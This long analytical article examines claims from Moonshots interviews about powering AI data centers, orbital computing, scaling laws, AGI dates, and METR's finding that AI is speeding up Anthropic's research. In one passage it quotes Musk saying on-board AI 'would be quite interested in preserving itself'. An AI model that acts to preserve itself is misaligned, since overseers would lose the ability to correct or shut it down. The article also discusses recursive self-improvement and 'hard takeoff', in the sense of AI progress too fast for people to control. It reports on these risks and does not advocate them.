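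The design is sound. A constant gigawatt uses 24 gigawatt-hours a day, which 5 GW of panels can produce in just under five hours of full sun, and the batteries can carry the load for 19 hours. At 8 cents per watt, the panels account for only $400 million of the $6 billion, so making them eight times cheaper would cut the total by about 6 percent. The batteries would cost $2.4 billion at Tesla's Wyoming price. If sodium-ion cells were ten times cheaper, as Diamandis suggests they could be, the plant would cost about a third less.

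Naam himself raises the problem of winter. London gets one-sixth as much sunlight in January as in July, and batteries that last one night can't make up the difference. Enough batteries to run a 1 GW site for a month would cost $90 billion, nearly twice as much as the data center. The owner could instead install several times as many panels or keep gas turbines for the dark months, but either would raise the price above $6.

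When Diamandis asked Musk whether the country had the lines to bring solar power out of the deserts, Musk suggested putting the data center there. A training run does not need to be close to its users. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Casey Handmer, a physicist who promotes solar power, discussed sites of 50,000 acres, or 78 square miles, for such data centers. That much land is easier to find in Nevada than near most cities.

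### Nuclear power and fusion

Diamandis says the cheapest nuclear option is to keep existing reactors open. He calls Germany's closures a mistake and cites France as a model, saying it gets 80 percent of its electricity from nuclear power, though the share was closer to two-thirds in 2024. Keeping a reactor open preserves existing supply without adding any, so when an AI company buys the output of a working plant, the plant's other customers have to find electricity elsewhere.

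Restarting a closed reactor does add supply. In 2024, Constellation agreed to restart its 835 MW unit at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and sell the power to Microsoft. It put the cost at $1.6 billion, or about $1.90 per watt, and expected the unit to start in 2027 or 2028. That is a third of the Emirati solar plant's price per watt, and the reactor runs through the winter. But few closed American reactors are in good enough condition to restart, so restarts can add only a few gigawatts.

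New reactors could supply much more, but they take far longer. The last American plant, Vogtle in Georgia, opened seven years late and cost about $35 billion for 2.2 GW, so Diamandis's figure of $15 per watt is about right. His figure of $4 per watt for the cheapest Chinese reactors suggests that much of the American cost comes from inexperience and slow construction rather than the physics. Naam's rule is that the first unit of any new model runs late and over budget, and that builders need three to five units to fix the design's problems.

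Small modular reactors should reach that number sooner, because they are smaller and factories can make more of the parts. The companies promise them for about 2030, but Naam expects delays. Early reactors are also expensive. In 2025 Ontario approved four 300 MW reactors at a cost of C$20.9 billion, or roughly US$12.50 per watt, with the first due around 2030.

Naam has more hope for reactors built entirely in factories, and names the start-ups Aalo and Radiant. "Construction is a dirty word," he told Diamandis. "Manufacturing gets cheaper." He is relying on Wright's law again, which requires producing many units. Radiant's portable reactor produces about 1 MW, so a large data center would need a thousand of them. Producing that many would lower the price quickly if the first few work, but nobody knows the starting price.

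The newsletter says that nuclear power's comeback "rides on SMRs and fusion", while Musk dismisses fusion on Earth. He told Diamandis that building small fusion reactors was "farcical" when the sun already provides fusion power for free, and compared it to running a tiny ice maker in Antarctica. This does not address solar power's winter problem. A fusion plant would be worth having wherever it produced steady power for less than solar panels with enough storage.

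A better reason to doubt fusion is that no fusion plant sells electricity yet. In 2022 a fusion reaction at an American laboratory released more energy than the lasers delivered to the fuel, but the lasers drew about a hundred times more from the grid than they delivered. The start-up Helion has a contract to supply Microsoft with 50 MW from 2028. Even if Helion delivers on time, that is a twentieth of the power a 1 GW data center needs, so fusion can have little effect on AI this decade.

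### Data centers in orbit

When it is hard to bring enough power to a data center, a company can put the data center where the power is. Panthalassa, a start-up that CBS News has covered, wants to float data centers at sea and run them on wave power. Musk wants to put them on satellites, which in the right orbit get constant sunlight all year.

In the January interview, Musk said rockets would lift a million tons of satellites a year, with each ton carrying 100 kilowatts of solar-powered computing, for a total of 100 GW a year. Diamandis had worked out that this meant 500,000 satellites and over 8,000 flights a year of Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, or about one an hour. Musk called 10,000 flights a year reasonable and few compared with aircraft flights. He also saw a way to reach a terawatt a year from Earth, and 100 terawatts from factories on the Moon, where an electromagnetic catapult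 could launch satellites into space.

At 10,000 flights, each Starship carries 100 tons, or 10 MW of computing. The cost of launch per watt then depends on the price of a flight:

| Price per kilogram | Price per flight | Launch cost per watt |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $1 million | $0.10 |
| $100 | $10 million | $1 |
| $1,500 | $150 million | $15 |

The price in the last row is close to the list price of a fully loaded Falcon Heavy, an older SpaceX rocket. According to The Singju Post's transcript, Musk said the price has to fall "well below $100 a kilogram". At $10, the cost of launch would be trivial next to the $50 per watt that a data center costs on the ground.

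But cheap launch would not make the rest of the data center cheap. The chips account for $35 of the $50, and they cost as much in space as in Memphis. Free sunlight saves about $2.20 per watt in electricity over five years, so launch has to cost less than about $220 per kilogram for that saving to cover it. Google reached a similar figure in a 2025 study of its orbital project, Suncatcher, and expected launch prices to fall to $200 per kilogram in the mid-2030s.

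Speed is a better argument for orbital data centers. At ordinary rents, a gigawatt data center earns about $1 per watt each month, so an orbital one that opened a year before its rival on the ground would earn an extra $12 per watt. That could pay for launches at more than $1,000 per kilogram. But this works only if Starship flies often before utilities and turbine makers catch up. Musk's case is therefore stronger if data centers have to wait until 2032 for the grid than if they can connect in Texas in 18 months.

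The weight estimate may be the weakest part of the calculation. One of Nvidia's standard Blackwell racks weighs about 1.36 tons and uses 120 kilowatts, or 88 kilowatts per ton. The rack alone would exceed Musk's weight allowance, even before adding solar panels and cooling. Engineers can strip out the heavy frame and redesign the rest, but if they manage only 50 kilowatts per ton, the number of flights and the launch cost per watt both double.

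Satellites can cool themselves by radiating heat, though critics often say cooling is impossible in space because there is no air to carry heat away. A panel at 60 degrees Celsius radiates about 1,250 watts per square meter from its two faces combined, so shedding 1 GW would take around 0.8 square kilometers of radiator. The solar panels would cover about four times that area. The remaining difficulties are the weight and plumbing of the cooling system.

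Radiation can corrupt data and wear out chips. Google put one of its AI chips in a proton beam and found that the memory, the most sensitive part, began to malfunction at nearly three times the dose Google expected over five years in orbit. That is encouraging, though the test covered only one type of chip in a laboratory. Broken chips are a bigger worry, because no technician can replace them. The usual reply is to launch spares and write off the satellite after about five years, when its chips would be obsolete anyway, but a satellite that fails in its first year would still be a total loss.

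Communication matters most for training, because the chips have to stay synchronized. Google proposes flying satellites within a few hundred meters of each other and linking them with lasers. SpaceX already connects about 9,000 Starlink satellites by laser, but they are much farther apart and carry internet traffic, which needs far less capacity than training. Running finished models is easier, since each satellite can serve its own users.

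Diamandis told Musk that satellites might collide because the orbits with constant sunlight would fill quickly. Musk replied that other orbits would also work, that the AI on board "would be quite interested in preserving itself", and that anyone able to launch a million tons a year could also bring old satellites down.

The early hardware is tiny compared with these plans. A Chinese group launched 12 computing satellites in May 2025, and Google planned to fly two prototypes by early 2027. Starcloud's first satellite, launched in November 2025, carried one Nvidia H100, a chip that draws about 700 watts. Musk's 100 GW would power more than 140 million of these chips.

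## From more compute to a date for AGI

Most of the new power sources would arrive after the show's earliest date for AGI. Musk gave that date in the interview at Tesla's Texas factory on December 22, 2025, two weeks before its release. "I think we'll hit AGI next year in 2026," he said in The Singju Post's transcript, and he was confident that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030. Blundin called 2030 "way pessimistic" and argued that AGI, once it exists, will soon improve its own algorithms by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

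| Who | When | Forecast | Meaning of the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt | July 2025 | superintelligence within ten years | beyond the sum of all humans |
| Musk | December 2025 | AGI in 2026 | none given |
| Musk | December 2025 | a further milestone by 2030 | beyond all humans combined |
| "San Francisco consensus", as Schmidt described it | March 2026 | superintelligence in two to three years | AI that improves itself faster than people can |
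| Chamath Palihapitiya, investor | October 2026 | AGI may already be here | powerful systems in laboratories, not yet widely usable |

Schmidt's definition of superintelligence, quoted in *Ex-Google CEO says superintelligence is tech's holy grail* (Smith, 2025), matches almost word for word what Musk expects by 2030. Their dates for the same event therefore differ by up to five years.

It is harder to tell what the speakers mean by AGI. In the same interview, Musk said that AI could not yet do rocket engineering and would probably be "meaningfully helpful" a year later. An AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work would do more than help, so Musk seems to have had a looser definition in mind. Palihapitiya's is looser still. *Chamath Says AGI Is Here* (Alex, 2026) reports that he thinks AGI has arrived in some form but that a lack of data centers, power and technicians keeps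 it from most users. He also says he has assembled nearly 6 GW of power projects, which would benefit from that shortage.

Two shorter-term forecasts from the Musk interview are easier to check. Blundin said math "gets crushed in a year". OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem nine months later supports him, though it is only one problem. Musk expected his next model, Grok 5, to be nearly perfect on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert questions in many subjects. He said Grok 4 scored about 52 percent, excluding questions with images.

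### What scaling laws measure

The scaling laws behind the show's argument have a simple form:

error ∝ compute^(−*a*)

The error here is in guessing the next fragment of text, and it is small when the model gave a high probability to the fragment that came next. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) estimates *a* at about 0.05. Ten times the compute then multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11 percent. Halving the error takes about a million (2^20) times the compute.

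Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind changed the recipe in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models and found that builders had been making models too large and feeding them too little text. Their formula has separate terms for the number of adjustable values in the model, *N*, and the amount of training text, *D*:

error = floor + *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28

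The floor is there because nobody can predict text perfectly, however large the model.

Neither formula gives the error at which a model could do a lawyer's job. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho found that such laws closely fit performance on actual tasks in only 39 percent of cases. More compute usually helps, but how much it helps with a given task is hard to predict.

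Since 2024, labs have also spent heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training rewards the attempts that succeed. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours to study it in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). As compute increased, performance followed an S-shaped curve that flattened near a ceiling, and the early part of the curve predicted the rest well. The ceiling depended on the training method, so once a lab reaches it, a better method would help more than another gigawatt of power.

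A lab can also use more compute at inference by letting the model reason for longer. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated from OpenAI's published charts that an improvement that takes 100 times more compute at inference would take about 10,000 times more in reinforcement learning. But the lab pays for training once and for longer reasoning every time someone asks a question, so progress that relies on inference needs more electricity for every user.

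Schmidt's argument that scaling will continue is simpler. "The ultimate scaling laws are not done yet," he told the audience in March 2026, according to The Singju Post's transcript. He said he keeps asking friends when the curve will flatten, and that nobody has seen it happen, though he is sure a limit exists. Blundin asked whether that limit would be capital, or whether adding scale would stop working. Schmidt answered the part about capital, then moved on to electricity without saying whether adding scale would stop working.

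Schmidt gave a good example of what compute can do. A programmer he knows writes a specification and a test, starts the AI at seven in the evening and goes to bed. By four in the morning it has done what Schmidt says would once have taken ten Google programmers six months. This works because the system can use the test to check whether it has succeeded. Epoch AI also found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check.

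### Musk's hundredfold gain

Musk thinks most AI researchers have missed how much better the algorithms can get. He told Diamandis and Blundin that a model could hold about a hundred times more intelligence than today's models of the same file size, running on the same computer. He expects better algorithms, better chips and bigger budgets to combine for a tenfold improvement every year "for the foreseeable future".

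Musk offered no measurements, and Blundin accepted the claim because Musk sees the field up close. Later in the interview, Musk did give a reason to think that much better algorithms exist. He said the instructions for building a brain fit in human DNA, which is not very long, so the basic algorithm of intelligence cannot be complicated. He also called the brain a "20-watt meat computer". This is a fair argument that today's systems waste a great deal of energy, but it doesn't help predict when AGI will arrive, because the brain's design took hundreds of millions of years to evolve.

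Measured rates of progress do make a hundredfold gain look possible within a few years. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a hundredfold gain takes four and a half years. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao and colleagues, 2025) found that capability per unit of model size doubles every three and a half months. That would give a hundredfold gain in two years, which is closer to Musk's claim.

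One reason for the difference is that a small model can learn from the answers of a large one. Capability per gigabyte can then rise quickly, but somebody has to train the large model first. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found that most of the algorithmic gains they studied appeared only in large models, and that small models had improved far more slowly. If that still holds, a lab short of compute will also get less from its new algorithms.

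Musk's tenfold yearly gain is close to the recent trend. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used to train the largest models grows four to five times a year, and multiplying by three to account for better algorithms gives about 13. But this is a gain in effective compute, not intelligence. At an exponent of 0.05, a tenfold gain would lower prediction error by 11 percent a year, or 37 percent over four years. That could be enough for AGI, but the scaling law doesn't show whether it is.

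### What a power shortage does to the dates

In the same conversation Musk said that electricity generation and cooling would limit AI for at least two more years. That is a reason to expect AGI later, unless better algorithms make up for the missing compute. The size of the delay depends on two rates:

yearly gain = growth in training compute × growth in algorithmic efficiency

Money is one limit on compute. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026), SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel put this year's capital spending at a little over $1 trillion (Diamandis's $650 billion covers only Big Tech) and expected more than $2 trillion in 2028. That is growth of about 40 percent a year. If each dollar also buys 40 percent more computing each year, total compute doubles annually, well below the four- to fivefold annual growth of recent years. With no new power,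 compute could grow only as fast as chips become more efficient, assumed here to be 40 percent a year.

| Case | Compute | Algorithms | Yearly gain | Time for three years of recent progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trend | 4.5× | 3× | 13.5× | 3 years |
| Patel's spending forecast | 2× | 3× | 6× | 4.4 years |
| No new power | 1.4× | 3× | 4.2× | 5.4 years |
| No new power, faster algorithms | 1.4× | 10× | 14× | 3 years |

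If no new power were added, a three-year forecast would become one of more than five years. The last row shows how Musk could be right about both the shortage and the early date, but that scenario requires algorithms to improve about three times as fast each year as Ho and colleagues measured.

A leading lab could avoid some of the delay by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Dylan Patel said that OpenAI and Anthropic already get about a third of new compute and that their share is rising. They can also move a larger share of their chips from serving customers to research. Both measures help for a few years at most, since neither share can exceed 100 percent.

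### AI that speeds up AI research

Blundin expected superintelligence well before 2030 because of recursive self-improvement. Musk went further on another episode of Moonshots, saying "We're in the hard takeoff", a term for AI progress too fast for people to control or even follow.

Schmidt was more careful in March 2026. He had spent the previous week reviewing research on self-improvement, and said scientists did not agree on how to achieve it. Some laboratory tests worked, but only in limited cases that he described as demos. His own standard was whether a system could follow the instruction "Start. Now learn everything, discover things and tell me what you learned," which none could do yet.

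Better evidence came in November from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It sent a team to Anthropic for 11 weeks to examine internal test scores and data on computing and staffing, and to interview about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

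The uncertainty is large. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the old rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other ways of analyzing the tests give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

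METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. It tentatively guessed that AI help with the research accounted for about 80 percent of it. This is a problem for forecasts based only on power and chips, which would have missed most of the acceleration. Power still matters because the AI assistants also run on chips, but how a company uses its chips seems to matter more than the show's argument implies.

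A doubling is also much less than a hard takeoff, since it means two years of progress in one, with people still directing the work. What happens next depends on a loop, which Davidson (2026) breaks into stages in *Updates from METR report*: better models supply more research labor, which adds to the total research effort, which produces better models. Davidson now expects AI to automate AI research sooner, but has become only moderately more confident that progress will then explode. Researchers have to test ideas by training models, so a shortage of chips could hold up even a million AI agents. The doubling at Anthropic shows that this limit has not stopped progress so far, but it could still take effect later.

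Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is less cautious and writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR found no clear bottleneck that would prevent it. But an extrapolation from one company over one year is weak support for such a large claim, and the extrapolation assumes that Davidson's loop stays strong even as the need for experiments grows.

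METR also reviewed what Anthropic had published about these risks in August. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Does the spending count as evidence?

If investors pay for data centers because they have heard that AGI is near, the building boom only reflects their belief, and using it to support the forecast counts the same opinion twice. Believing in AGI also doesn't always lead people to invest more. Palihapitiya thinks AGI may already exist, yet he told Diamandis that he was less invested than at any time in roughly 15 years.

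Defenders of the boom can reply that the companies have seen results the public has not. METR's work partly supports this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up competitors, so valuable private results do exist. But METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure about it. The shareholders of a hyperscaler, who bear much of the cost of construction, have not seen it.

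Revenue is more independent, because customers can pay for working code without having an opinion about AGI. Dylan Patel said that the labs now fund more of their growth from sales, and that Anthropic's revenue had reached as much as $50 million per megawatt of computing, which costs $10 million to $15 million. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026.

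Most of that acceleration came from Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year while OpenAI grew three- to fourfold. Todd leaves open whether Anthropic can keep up that pace once it earns most of the total. Sales like these are strong evidence that AI is useful, and they help pay for more chips. But they are weak evidence for AGI in 2026 or 2030, because a very good programming tool could earn as much without becoming AGI.

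### How long a task AI can finish

METR's time horizon is the most direct measure of progress toward AGI. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

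If the trend continues, models will reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about October 2028:

log₂(2,000 ÷ 27) × 3.6 months ≈ 22 months

This is much faster than the extrapolation in Metatrends, where Diamandis did not expect AI to complete two-year projects until 2035. He required 80 percent success instead of 50, which makes the horizon several times shorter, but at the current rate that delays the date by less than a year.

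The trend is more reliable than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If horizons double every 3.6 months, an error that large shifts the date by only about four months.

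Even forecasters who follow this trend closely have found it hard to judge. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, after a new model reached about 12 hours, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her software forecasts had been much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original prediction, but the comparison is rough because METR had by then switched to harder tasks.

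A larger doubt is whether models can do tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So a model might finish a year-long programming project and still be poor at deciding which project is worth a year. That model would not meet the strict definition of AGI, and Musk's forecast has less than four weeks left to come true.

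Two founders of Google DeepMind had already given dates only a few years later than Musk's. In 2025 Demis Hassabis expected AGI, meaning a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, around 2030. Shane Legg has long put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at about 50 percent. He means a system that can do the mental tasks most people can do, a much lower standard than matching the best scientists.

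Hassabis has proposed testing for the higher bar by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. To pass, the system would have to choose a promising question as well as answer it, and METR found that today's models are weakest at choosing.
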